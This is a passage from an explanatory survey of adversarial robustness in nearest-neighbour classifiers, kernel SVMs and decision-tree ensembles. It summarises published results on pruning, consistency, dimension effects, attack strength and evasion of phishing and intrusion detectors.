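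With three classes, the size of the largest matching no longer gives the smallest number of examples to delete. If one example from each class conflicts with the other two, the largest matching contains only one pair, but two examples must be deleted. Finding the smallest number is NP-hard in general, but a simple greedy method deletes at most twice as many examples as necessary and still leaves the classes properly separated.

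Wang and colleagues considered keeping the largest well-separated subset without protecting any examples, but rejected this because that subset can be unstable even with a lot of data. Yang and colleagues reply, in effect, that protecting confident examples steers the classifier towards the Bayes optimal one, which may be fragile. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) gives an extreme example in which the more likely label alternates in stripes narrower than the attack radius. The Bayes optimal classifier then has a robust accuracy of zero, while a classifier that always outputs the same label gets half the inputs right.

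Yang and colleagues therefore aim for a different ideal, the r-optimal classifier. It assigns each class a region, keeps the regions at least 2r apart, and places them so that as many inputs as possible fall in the region of their own class. Yang and colleagues prove that no classifier has higher robust accuracy at radius r. Adversarial pruning solves the same problem using the training examples in place of the full distribution.

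### What pruning gains and costs

Wang and colleagues tested their modified 1-NN on three small datasets. The first, half-moons, had 2,000 artificial points in two noisy crescents. The second had 1,000 training images each of the digits 1 and 7. The third had 500 records of abalone, a shellfish, each with seven measurements for predicting whether the animal was older than 10.5 years. The modified classifier beat ordinary 1-NN at every attack radius on the half-moons and the abalone. On the digits it was slightly worse at small radii and better at large ones. The altered digits were already ambiguous to people at an ℓ2 radius of 3, which is further evidence that the radius of 8.4 in Hagai and Weiss's MNIST test was too large.

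Attacks transferred from a neural network had little effect on 1-NN, even though the two classifiers agreed on 99.1% of the unaltered test digits. The attacks changed many pixels slightly. Brightening a pixel that is dark in most 1s and most 7s moves the image away from the stored examples of both digits, so the nearest stored example often stays the same.

These results were measured with attacks that are far from the best possible, including the straight-line attack. On 1s and 7s, Yang and colleagues found that the straight-line attack needed an average ℓ∞ change of 0.161, while their exact attack needed only 0.070. The modified 1-NN may therefore be much less robust than it appeared.

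Yang and colleagues used the exact attack to evaluate 1-NN on nine two-class datasets, with every measurement scaled from 0 to 1. They first reduced each image to 25 numbers. The table shows results for 1-NN before and after pruning with r = 0.3 on six of the datasets. The last column is the average ℓ∞ change needed to alter the output.

| Dataset | Training examples kept | Clean accuracy | Average change needed |
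|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer records | 473 of 483 | 95.0% → 95.0% | 0.137 → 0.193 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 11,128 of 13,007 | 97.5% → 96.5% | 0.070 → 0.097 |
| T-shirts and shirts | 7,348 of 12,000 | 80.0% → 76.5% | 0.029 → 0.075 |
| Half-moons | 1,144 of 2,000 | 92.0% → 84.0% | 0.058 → 0.161 |
| Fourclass (two measurements) | 453 of 662 | 100% → 75.0% | 0.090 → 0.278 |
| Diabetes records | 379 of 568 | 69.5% → 66.0% | 0.035 → 0.164 |

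Pruning increased the average change needed to fool the classifier on all nine datasets. It outperformed Wang and colleagues' method on five and matched it on four. The same pruned data also made decision trees and random forests harder to fool. Adding adversarial examples to the training set made 1-NN easier to fool on eight of the nine datasets, probably because many of the added examples landed among those of the other class, creating new overlap.

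The averages overstate the benefit of pruning because Yang and colleagues computed them only on inputs that the classifier got right. On Fourclass, pruning tripled the average change needed, but the classifier then got a quarter of the test inputs wrong without any attack. On the diabetes data, pruning with r = 0.3 gave 1-NN the largest increase, almost fivefold, but left it no more accurate than a classifier that ignores its input. It scored 66.0%, the same as 3-NN pruned with r = 0.5, which gave every test record the same label. For T-shirts and shirts, pruning with r = 0.5 left 6,000 of the 12,000 examples, the size of one class, and the resulting classifier was useless.

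Pruning works best when the classes overlap a little and the radius is modest. With r = 0.1 on the half-moons, it deleted 298 of the 2,000 points, and the average change needed rose from 0.058 to 0.151, while clean accuracy fell by only half a point. On the 1s and 7s, pruning with the same radius deleted only three points and brought almost no gain, because the two digits hardly overlap at that distance.

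### Which methods become robust with more data

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri ask which methods reach the best possible robust accuracy as the training set grows without limit. They call a method r-consistent if its robust accuracy at any radius slightly below r approaches the highest any classifier can achieve at r.

The analysis covers methods that take a weighted vote of the training labels. For good clean accuracy on well-separated classes, the weight on far-away examples has to vanish only at the input itself as the data grows. Robustness requires it to vanish even at the worst point the attacker can reach.

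When the classes are more than 2r apart, k-NN meets this condition as long as k shrinks to zero as a fraction of the training set, so k = 1 is enough. Kernel classifiers meet it if the similarity falls off quickly with distance and the kernel narrows as the data grows. The widely used Gaussian kernel qualifies. If the classes overlap, both methods are still r-consistent after adversarial pruning.

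Histogram classifiers fail even when the classes are well separated. They divide the space into cells, label each cell by a vote of the training points in it, and give empty cells a default label. Suppose that class A fills the interval from 0 to 0.25, class B fills the interval from 0.5 to 1, and the default label is B. The cell between 0.25 and 0.5 is always empty, so it gets the label B. An attacker who can move a point by up to 0.1 can push any class A point above 0.15 into that cell. If the classes are equally common, robust accuracy stays at 80% however much data there is, although clean accuracy approaches 100%.

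A badly chosen kernel can fail too. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri describe one whose similarity stops falling beyond a certain distance. They place 10% of the training examples at −1 and the other 90% at 1, with the opposite label. Suppose an attacker moves an input from −1 to −0.7. Once the kernel is narrow enough, every training example gets the same weight, so the classifier predicts the majority label even though the examples with that label are much farther away.

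They also ran 1-NN and a histogram classifier on half-moons without noise, using an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. As the training set grew, the robust accuracy of 1-NN approached 100% and that of the histogram approached 50%. More data made the histogram's cells smaller, which left more empty cells next to the examples of one class. On noisy half-moons with pruning, robust accuracy was about 80% for 1-NN and about 70% for the histogram.

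### Why dimension matters

A guarantee that holds with unlimited data is of little use if approaching it takes an astronomical amount of data, and the amount needed depends on the data's dimension. A small photograph has 3,072 numbers, but the intrinsic dimension of such data may be far lower. *It Is All About Data* (2023) defines intrinsic dimension as the number of features in a minimal representation of the data. Photographs of one object on a turntable, for example, lie along a curve because the angle alone determines the whole image.

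*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* points out that a robust classifier has to be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the thin surface on which a class lies, and that the tube extends in all 3,072 dimensions. Adversarial training only makes the network correct in balls around the training examples, and with realistic amounts of data these balls can leave much of the tube uncovered. The Voronoi cells of 1-NN can cover the whole tube, so 1-NN only needs examples spread densely over the surface itself.

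The amount of data that 1-NN needs therefore depends on the dimension of the surface, not on the number of pixels, and it grows very quickly with that dimension. With ten steps along each direction, a two-dimensional surface takes 100 examples and a twenty-dimensional one takes 10²⁰.

The same work helps explain why networks trained against ℓ∞ changes do badly against ℓ2 changes. Suppose one class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 3 with the same centre. The most robust boundary in ℓ2 is the sphere of radius 2, which is 1 away from both classes. The most robust boundary in ℓ∞ has a different shape, and in 3,072 dimensions it comes within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.05 of the inner sphere. This distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. A network could therefore learn the most robust ℓ∞ boundary and still be easy to fool with small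 ℓ2 changes.

High intrinsic dimension also makes it easier to change which example is nearest. In *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2017) measure the dimension around each input by how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. They show that the average change needed to make the k-th nearest neighbour the nearest shrinks as this local dimension rises.

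A rough calculation shows why. If the number of examples within distance s of the input grows like s², as in two dimensions, the 100th nearest example is about 10 times as far away as the nearest. If it grows like s⁵⁰, as in fifty dimensions, the 100th nearest is only about 10% farther away. Suppose the nearest example is at distance 1 and the two examples lie in perpendicular directions from the input. The input must then move about 4.9 to reach the bisector between them in two dimensions, but only about 0.07 in fifty. If the 100th example has a different label, a change of that size may be enough for an attack to succeed. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020) adds that the required change, relative to the distances involved, also varies less from input to input as the dimension rises, so fewer inputs are safe by luck.

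### How much error an attacker can force

If classes overlap, even the best classifier may lose accuracy under attack. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how much, for two classes and ℓ2 changes of up to r. They compare every classifier with the Bayes optimal one on unaltered inputs. The ordinary excess risk E₀ is a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs minus the error rate of the Bayes optimal classifier. The adversarial excess risk Eᵣ is the classifier's error rate under attack minus that same benchmark. If Bᵣ is the share of inputs that lie within r of a place where the classifier's output changes, then

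½(E₀ + Bᵣ) ≤ Eᵣ ≤ E₀ + Bᵣ

The proof considers each input separately. If the classifier outputs the same label everywhere within distance r of the input, the attacker can't change the output. If both labels occur within that distance, the attacker can always produce the wrong one, whatever the true label is, so the classifier's error at that input is 1. This exceeds the Bayes optimal classifier's error there by between 1/2 and 1.

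Suppose the Bayes optimal classifier has a 10% error rate, and another classifier has a 12% error rate and 5% of inputs within r of its boundary. The second classifier's error rate under attack is then between 13.5% and 17%. A robust classifier needs to be accurate and to have few inputs near its boundary.

How small both can be depends on two properties of the data. The smoothness β limits how abruptly η can change, and β = 1 means that η changes at most in proportion to distance. The margin exponent α limits how many inputs are ambiguous: the share of inputs with η within t of 1/2 is at most proportional to t^α. If η is equally smooth in every direction and αβ is below 1, the best achievable adversarial excess risk in the worst case is of order

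n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1))

The first term is the error that comes from having limited data. The second is the error the attack adds, which remains in the worst case even if the classifier's designer knows the distribution exactly. For r = 0.01, β = 1 and α = 0.5, the second term is 0.01^0.75, or about 0.03. Ignoring constants, an attacker who can move inputs by 0.01 can raise the error rate by about three percentage points. If αβ is above 1, the error the attack adds is only proportional to r.

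Dimension enters through the first term. With the same β and α and 50,000 training examples, that term is about 0.017 for two measurements per input and 0.995 for 3,072, which is too large to guarantee anything. These values don't predict results for photographs, because Zhang and colleagues assume that the inputs fill the whole space, and photographs occupy only a thin part of it.

The formula for the second term comes from a tradeoff between ordinary accuracy and robustness that applies to every classifier. Suppose that most of a region belongs to class A, but class B is slightly more likely in a narrow patch of width h. Ignoring the patch loses ordinary accuracy of order h^(β+1). Labelling it B creates a boundary and makes inputs within r of that boundary vulnerable, a loss of order r. The two losses are equal when h = r^(1/(β+1)), which is 0.1 for r = 0.01 and β = 1. The margin condition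 allows about three patches of this width, and a loss of 0.01 from each gives the total of 0.03.

A robust classifier should therefore ignore details up to 0.1 wide, ten times the attack radius r. Zhang and colleagues' method does this by fitting simple curves to the labels in cells at least that wide. Predicting a number requires less smoothing. Peng and Yang (2025) showed in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* that a width of order r is enough, because a small change in the input shifts a smooth prediction only slightly, whereas it can flip the label in classification.

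Heavier smoothing lowers ordinary accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues calculated the trade-off for β up to 1 and αβ below 1. In the same example, if a classifier's ordinary excess risk may be at most 0.001, the risk added by an attack is about 0.1. Allowing an ordinary excess risk of 0.008 halves the added risk to 0.05. Allowing 0.03 lowers it to 0.03, and giving up more accuracy doesn't reduce it further.

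The conflict can be mild in practice. In a one-dimensional example with r = 1/√n, requiring the best ordinary rate multiplies the adversarial excess risk by n^(1/24), ignoring constants, which is less than two for a million training examples.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with pruned nearest-neighbour classifiers and adversarially trained networks. They used 569 breast-cancer cases, each with three measurements, and averaged the test error over 17 attack radii from 0 to 0.08.

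| Method | Average test error |
|---|---|
| Smoothed classifier of Zhang and colleagues | 6.35% |
| Network trained with PGD | 6.79% |
| Network trained with TRADES | 7.01% |
| k-NN with adversarial pruning | 8.92% |
| Modified 1-NN of Wang and colleagues | 9.61% |

Both nearest-neighbour methods did worse than the networks, even though a test with so few measurements should have suited them. The smoothed classifier, which also has no deep layers, did slightly better than the networks. Its cell widths were chosen by testing them under attack on held-out cases, whereas pruning only enforces a gap between training examples, without checking how many inputs end up near the boundary.

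## Kernel support vector machines on images whose best classifier is known

A network may be easy to fool because of the data or because of how it was trained. To tell which, one has to know whether the Bayes optimal classifier for the task is robust. Nobody can compute that classifier for real photographs, so Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, generated images from distributions they knew exactly.

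### Building the images

They started from MNIST digits and from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" or "eyeglasses". For each class they fitted a mixture of factor analysers, which is a distribution made of many thin Gaussian clouds. An image from one cloud has the form

x = μ + Az + η

Here μ is the cloud's average image and z is a list of random numbers, ten for faces and six for digits. The matrix A turns those numbers into coordinated changes across the pixels, and η adds a little independent noise to each pixel. Each cloud is therefore a thin slab, and many slabs together approximate a curved surface.

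Richardson and Weiss then drew new training and test images from the fitted distributions. They could compute the probability density of any image under each class, p₁(x) and p₂(x), so they could apply the Bayes optimal classifier, which picks the class with the higher density. They made 12 two-class problems from the faces and three from the digits, and the optimal classifier was almost 100% accurate on all of them. The images are somewhat blurry but realistic. On real photographs, networks trained on the generated faces were only about five percentage points less accurate than networks trained on real faces.

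### When the best classifier is robust

If every slab has the same, very small thickness and the same spread along its main directions, the optimal classifier outputs the class of the nearest slab. If slabs of different classes are also at least d apart, a change shorter than d/2 leaves almost every image closer to its own class. This is the same argument as the 1-NN certificate, with slabs in place of stored examples, and it does not depend on the number of pixels. In the male/female problem, images were on average 6.2 from the nearest slab of the other class, and fooling the optimal classifier took an average ℓ2 change of 3.3, about half that distance.

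The optimal classifier can be fragile when one class varies much more than the other. Take a single measurement that averages 0 in class 1, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and averages 5 in class 2, with a standard deviation of 1. The two densities are equal at about 0.06, and above that the optimal classifier chooses class 2 because such values are even less probable under class 1. Nearly every class 1 input is therefore within 0.1 of the boundary.

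However, a robust classifier can exist even when the optimal one is fragile. Moving the boundary in this example to 2.5 would misclassify only 0.6% of class 2, and an attacker would then have to move a typical input of either class by about 2.5. The r-optimal classifier of Yang and colleagues makes this kind of trade between accuracy and robustness.

Richardson and Weiss built symmetric datasets, in which every cloud had the same small pixel noise, and asymmetric ones, in which each class had one extra cloud with much larger noise. For smiling faces, the average change needed to fool the optimal classifier was 3.1 in the symmetric version and 0.8 in the asymmetric one. Changes to the faces were almost invisible when they averaged less than 1.5 and easy to see at around 3.

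### The RBF kernel

A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary with the widest gap, or margin, between two classes. A linear SVM can only draw a flat boundary. A kernel SVM can draw a curved one, using the score

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class of training example xᵢ, αᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. The sign of the score gives the class. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel, is

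k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The kernel equals 1 at the training example, 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.01 at 3σ. Far from all the training examples, the score is close to b. The steepest slope of the kernel is 0.61/σ, so with fixed weights, doubling the width σ halves the fastest rate at which the score can change.

Width also affects how well the classifier fits individual examples. Suppose a cat at 0 has weight 3, a dog at 1 has weight 1, b is zero and all other examples are too far away to matter. The two contributions cancel at ½ + σ² ln 3.

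| Width σ | Boundary between cat and dog | Output for the dog at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | "cat" |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | "dog" |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | "dog" |

The wide kernel makes the cat hard to attack but misclassifies the dog. The narrow kernel fits both examples and puts the boundary almost halfway between them, as 1-NN would. Even with a wide kernel, SVM training could fit the dog by raising its weight, but only up to a cap set in advance.

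Widening the kernel adds robustness only up to a point, because an SVM with a very wide RBF kernel behaves like a linear SVM. When σ is much larger than the distances between images, exp(−u) is close to 1 − u. SVM training also makes the weights of the two classes add up to the same total, so the ‖x‖² terms cancel and the score becomes a linear function of x. Richardson and Weiss used the narrowest kernel that still gave high clean accuracy.

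### What each method learned

They trained a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, and both kinds of SVM on the symmetric datasets. The table gives the average ℓ2 change needed to fool each classifier.

| Problem | Optimal | Network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM | Clean accuracy of RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 | 96% |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 | 100% |
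| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 | 96% |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 | 100% |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 | 100% |

The other three classifiers had 100% clean accuracy on these five problems. Across all 15 problems, the network was at least 98% accurate but much easier to fool than the optimal classifier. The images cannot be the cause, because an accurate and robust classifier exists for them. Training on up to a million images brought no significant improvement, so a shortage of data was not the cause either. Using wider or deeper networks did not help significantly. TRADES produced a robust network at only one of the settings tried, and that network was clearly less accurate than the RBF SVM.

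The linear SVM was the most fragile, although it also maximises the margin. The best boundary for these images is curved, and even the widest margin a flat boundary can achieve is narrow.

Richardson and Weiss found the same ranking on real photographs, using five CelebA attributes and ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The RBF SVM was less accurate than the network there. It classified 89.7% of faces correctly as male or female, against the network's 94.7%, and was about 7 points less accurate on average on the CIFAR-10 pairs. They argue that networks might become robust with training that explicitly penalises fragile boundaries, and do not recommend a return to RBF SVMs.

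### Narrow kernels can stall an attack

The evidence against the networks is stronger than the evidence for the RBF SVM, because a better attack could still lower the SVM's measured robustness. Richardson and Weiss attacked the networks with Carlini–Wagner, a strong attack that searches for the smallest successful change. They mostly used a simpler gradient attack on the SVMs, though they got similar results when they repeated some of the experiments with Carlini–Wagner.

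The attacks could change an image by any amount, so they should always have succeeded, even if they had to turn the image into one of the other class. But the RBF SVM still classified 22% of the eyeglasses images correctly after the attack. The reported averages leave out such failures. Those images may have needed unusually large changes, or the attack may have stalled.

Narrow kernels make gradient descent likely to stall. In the two-point example with σ = 0.1, the score halfway between the cat and the dog is below 0.00001, so the gradient there is close to zero. In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) reduced σ from about 7 to 1 on MNIST. The share of 3s that plain gradient descent could turn into 4s fell from 100% to 5.3%, while clean accuracy stayed above 99%.

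Much of that apparent robustness may be gradient masking. With ten classes, the SVM computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Plain gradient descent lowers the top score, but it may also lower the runner-up. If the two fall from 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.05 and 0.02, their ratio stays at 2.5 and the output doesn't change. Han and Rubinstein's attack lowers this ratio instead. Against narrow RBF SVMs on MNIST, plain gradient descent succeeded about 24% of the time, while the ratio attack succeeded every time with about the same total change to the pixels.

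The ratio attack needed slightly less total change to fool RBF SVMs than to fool linear SVMs, about 18 compared with 20. But Richardson and Weiss found the RBF SVM more than twice as hard to fool as the linear one on digits. The two results are not directly comparable, because Han and Rubinstein added up the changes to all pixels and took coarse steps that can overshoot the boundary. The ratio attack would still be a useful check on the generated images if it were adapted to two classes.

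### Malware and transferred attacks

Attacks on kernel machines are older than most work on deep networks. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's structure. An attacker could add keywords, but removing content might have broken the file. Biggio and colleagues set each detector to flag 0.5% of harmless files, then followed the gradient of its score to choose which keywords to add.

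Adding five to ten keywords got malware past a linear SVM almost every time. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the most heavily weighted keyword until its count reached the limit of 100, then moved to the next. RBF SVMs were harder to evade but also failed as more keywords were added. Attackers without access to the detector did almost as well using a copy trained on 100 files.

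Neural networks at first seemed much more robust than either SVM, even the RBF SVM, which was harder to fool than the network in Richardson and Weiss's tests. But the networks' scores were nearly flat around many malicious files, so the attack made little progress. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, which gave the attack a direction even where the score was flat. The change made the attack far more effective against the networks and against an RBF SVM with a narrow kernel.

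In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested whether adversarial examples made for one kind of classifier also fool others. They trained a deep network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and 1-NN on MNIST. Of the adversarial examples made for logistic regression, the SVM misclassified 91.43% and the tree 87.42%. The tree's error ranged from 47.20% to 89.29% and the deep network's from 0.82% to 38.27%, depending on which classifier the examples were made for. 1-NN also resisted examples made for other classifiers fairly well, which agrees with the transfer results of Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri.

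These figures are weak evidence about RBF kernels, because the SVM was linear and so very similar to logistic regression. The attack was also strong, shifting pixels by up to 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1. The deep network's resistance to transferred examples did not protect it from direct attack. Transferred examples were still a practical danger, though. Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute using 800 queries to a digit classifier hosted by Amazon, which then misclassified 96.19% of the substitute's adversarial examples at a radius of 0.3. A classifier hosted by Google misclassified 88.94%.

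### A larger comparison in 2026

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues compared kernel machines and networks on more datasets, mostly with all ten classes at once. They trained kernel machines in three ways: as SVMs, by ridge regression (which fits the labels by least squares), and by logistic regression (which fits class probabilities). The table shows robust accuracy on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, at an ℓ∞ radius of 40/255.

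| Classifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| RBF kernel, logistic regression | 73.4% |
| Small convolutional network, adversarially trained | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network, adversarially trained | 20.1% |
| RBF kernel, SVM | 16.2% |
| RBF kernel, ridge regression | 12.5% |

The kernel alone cannot explain the top result, since the SVM with the same type of kernel did worse than both networks. The networks were also at a disadvantage because they were trained against changes of only 16/255. Kernel logistic regression had lower clean accuracy than almost all the other models.

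Yadav and colleagues looked for gradient masking with SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient by changing the input in random directions and recording how the loss changes. They found no sign of masking in these kernel machines, but where the score is almost flat, random changes reveal little more than the gradient does. They also found that narrower kernels gave higher robust accuracy, as Han and Rubinstein did with a weak attack. The 73.4% therefore needs to be tested with an attack designed for narrow kernels. Yadav and colleagues cite T. T. Wang's 2021 master's thesis, *Adversarial examples in simpler settings*, which found that SVMs with Gaussian kernels were not robust.

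They also developed an approximate form of adversarial training for kernel machines. It improved robustness further but took about 24 hours on a ten-class dataset, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression and 12 minutes for adversarial training of the small convolutional network.

Results on photographs were mixed. On SVHN, an RBF kernel machine that also learns which differences between images matter most did better than every other model. On CIFAR-10, the kernel machines' advantage nearly disappeared. In four of five randomly chosen pairs of classes, they beat ordinary fully connected networks by at most 4 points. The small convolutional network, without adversarial training, did about as well as the kernel machines against ℓ2 changes and better against ℓ∞ changes.

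## Decision-tree ensembles in phishing and network intrusion detection

Security software often classifies rows of measurements, such as the length of a web address or the number of packets in a connection. Tree ensembles are a common choice for such data because they are quick to train and accurate, without the large deficit in clean accuracy that k-NN has on photographs. But two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about their robustness. In one, a simple random search easily fooled them. The other proved that its ensembles would still catch almost every altered attack.

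### Why tree ensembles have no useful gradient

Each tree in an ensemble applies threshold tests that lead to a leaf, which holds the tree's output. A random forest trains many trees separately, each on its own random sample of the data, and averages their outputs. Boosting adds trees one at a time, training each to correct the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. XGBoost is a popular program for boosting. Both kinds of ensemble add up leaf values and compare the total with a cut-off.

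Suppose a phishing detector takes one measurement, x, adds the outputs of three trees, and reports phishing when the total is above zero. Tree A outputs −1 if x is below 3 and 2 otherwise. Tree B outputs 2 if x is below 4 and −1 otherwise. Tree C outputs −3 if x is below 1 and 0 otherwise.

| Value of x | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | −1 | 2 | −3 | −2 |
| From 1 to 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
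| From 3 to 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 or more | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The ensemble's total is constant within each interval and jumps at the thresholds. With several measurements, the intervals become boxes. The gradient inside a box is zero, so a high score against PGD would only reflect gradient masking. A tiny change can still flip the label at the edge of a box, as when moving x from 1 to 0.99 turns "phishing" into "harmless".

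Such jumps also occur in realistic models. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, trained XGBoost to predict whether a breast lump is malignant. Higher values of one cell-shape measurement usually point to cancer, but the predicted risk fell sharply and then rose again as that measurement increased within a tiny range. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly.

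### Finding the smallest evasion exactly

An ensemble has a finite number of boxes, so searching them all would find the nearest one with a different label, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of trees. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proved that even deciding whether any input gets a positive total is NP-complete. The proof starts from the classic logic problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and turns it into an ensemble. With 13 clauses, each clause becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and −13 if it is false, so the total is positive only if all 13 are true.

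Ensembles trained in practice may still be easier than this worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore wrote the search as a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each threshold gets a variable that is 1 if the measurement is below it and 0 otherwise. Further variables mark the active leaf of each tree, and constraints keep the leaves consistent with the thresholds.

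In the example, let p₁, p₃ and p₄ be the variables for the thresholds 1, 3 and 4. For an input at x = 3.5, the program simplifies to

minimise 2p₁ + 0.5p₃ + 0.5(1 − p₄) subject to 1 − 3p₁ − 3p₃ + 3p₄ ≤ 0 and p₁ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄

The solver minimises the distance x has to move, and the first constraint requires the total to be zero or less. The second keeps the answers consistent, because a number below 1 is also below 3 and 4. Without it, the solver could set p₃ = 1 and p₄ = 0, meaning x is below 3 but not below 4. The only solution that meets both constraints sets all three variables to 1, so the attacker has to move x by 2.5, to just below 1. For real ensembles, standard solvers search the combinations and discard whole groups that cannot improve on the best solution found so far.

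Kantchelian and colleagues trained several classifiers to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, then measured how much an attacker had to change each of 100 correctly classified images to get it misclassified. The boosted trees misclassified only 0.25% of unaltered test images and the random forest only 0.20%, but they were the easiest to fool under all four norms used to measure the changes. The RBF SVM seemed the hardest to fool, but the search for the smallest change was exact for the trees and only approximate for the SVM and the deep network, so it may have missed smaller changes that would fool those two. The best evidence that the trees are easier to fool comes from a shallow piecewise-linear network, for which the search was also exact and which needed larger changes than either tree ensemble.

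### XGBoost under two black-box attacks

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested tree ensembles on phishing websites and three collections of network traffic. They summarised each result with a robustness index, the average accuracy under attack over all ℓ∞ radii from zero to a maximum:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫₀^ε_max Acc(ε) dε

Acc(ε) is the accuracy at radius ε. If accuracy falls steadily from 100% to zero over the range, the index is 0.5. A classifier that always outputs the same label also scores 0.5 if the classes are equally common. The maximum radius was 0.3 standard deviations of each measurement.

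They used three black-box attacks. ZOO changes each measurement slightly and estimates the gradient from the resulting change in the loss. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted labels and searches along the boundary between them. Square Attack, the random search from AutoAttack, here changes random groups of measurements. The last three columns give the index under each attack.

| Data | Ensemble | Clean accuracy | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square |
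|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | Random forest | 97.7% | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing websites | XGBoost | 98.1% | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network intrusion) | Random forest | 96.4% | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network intrusion) | XGBoost | 97.4% | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | Random forest | 99.8% | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
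| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | XGBoost | 99.8% | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | Random forest | 99.8% | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | XGBoost | 99.9% | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

On the phishing data, ZOO hardly lowered XGBoost's accuracy, because a small change that crosses no threshold leaves the loss the same. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps made no difference. Square Attack makes larger changes, which can cross thresholds. With only 150 queries per input, it cut the index to 0.362, and even that figure is only an upper limit.

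ZOO worked somewhat better against the random forest. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to the smoother decision boundaries that come from averaging many trees. A forest's output is also constant within boxes of the feature space, but the forest trained on the phishing data had deeper trees than XGBoost, so it probably had more thresholds that a small change could cross.

The forest's much higher index under Square Attack on the phishing data may partly reflect where each program places its thresholds. Many of the 48 measurements take only two or three values. If a yes-or-no measurement equals 1 for half of the websites, its standard deviation is 0.5, and the attacker can change it by at most 0.15. That is too little to cross a threshold at 0.5, but if the threshold is exactly 1, lowering the value to 0.99 is enough. Kantchelian and colleagues note that threshold placement depends on the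 software. No real website has a yes-or-no measurement of 0.99, so restricting the attack to whole numbers would show how much of XGBoost's weakness a real attacker could exploit.

### Intrusion detectors under an exact search

In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained two tree ensembles and two neural networks (one convolutional, one a transformer) as detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of network traffic. Each record describes one connection, called a flow, with 82 measurements. Zaro let the attacker change 42 of them, mainly the number, size and timing of the packets the attacker's machine sends. The server's replies and the protocol flags stayed fixed.

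Zaro set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of harmless flows, then altered only malicious flows. The measurements were on a logarithmic scale, so a radius of 0.2 lets the attacker multiply or divide a typical measurement by about 1.9, and a radius of 0.5 by about 5.

For the tree ensembles, Zaro used the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues to check whether any permitted change would bring a flow's score below the detection threshold. If the program has no solution, the detector is certain to catch that flow. The table shows the share of malicious flows detected. The tree ensembles' results are given as ranges because the solver reached no answer for some flows.

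| Detector | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8% to 99.9% | 98.8% to 99.3% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.3% to 99.7% |
| Convolutional network | at most 90.9% | at most 18.7% |
| Transformer | at most 94.6% | at most 66.7% |

Zaro's heuristic search found a detection rate of 99.7% for both tree ensembles at radius 0.2, slightly below the exact search's minimum. The two searches therefore probably used slightly different flows or constraints, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison.

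The figures for the networks come from the strongest attack tried. Neither network had adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't show how trees would compare with a network trained to resist attack.

Some of the altered flows were impossible, for example because the bytes per second no longer matched the total bytes and the duration. Zaro repeated most of the heuristic attacks with eight such relationships enforced, and the results barely changed. Even so, some of the altered flows may not correspond to any real sequence of packets.

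### What could reconcile the two studies

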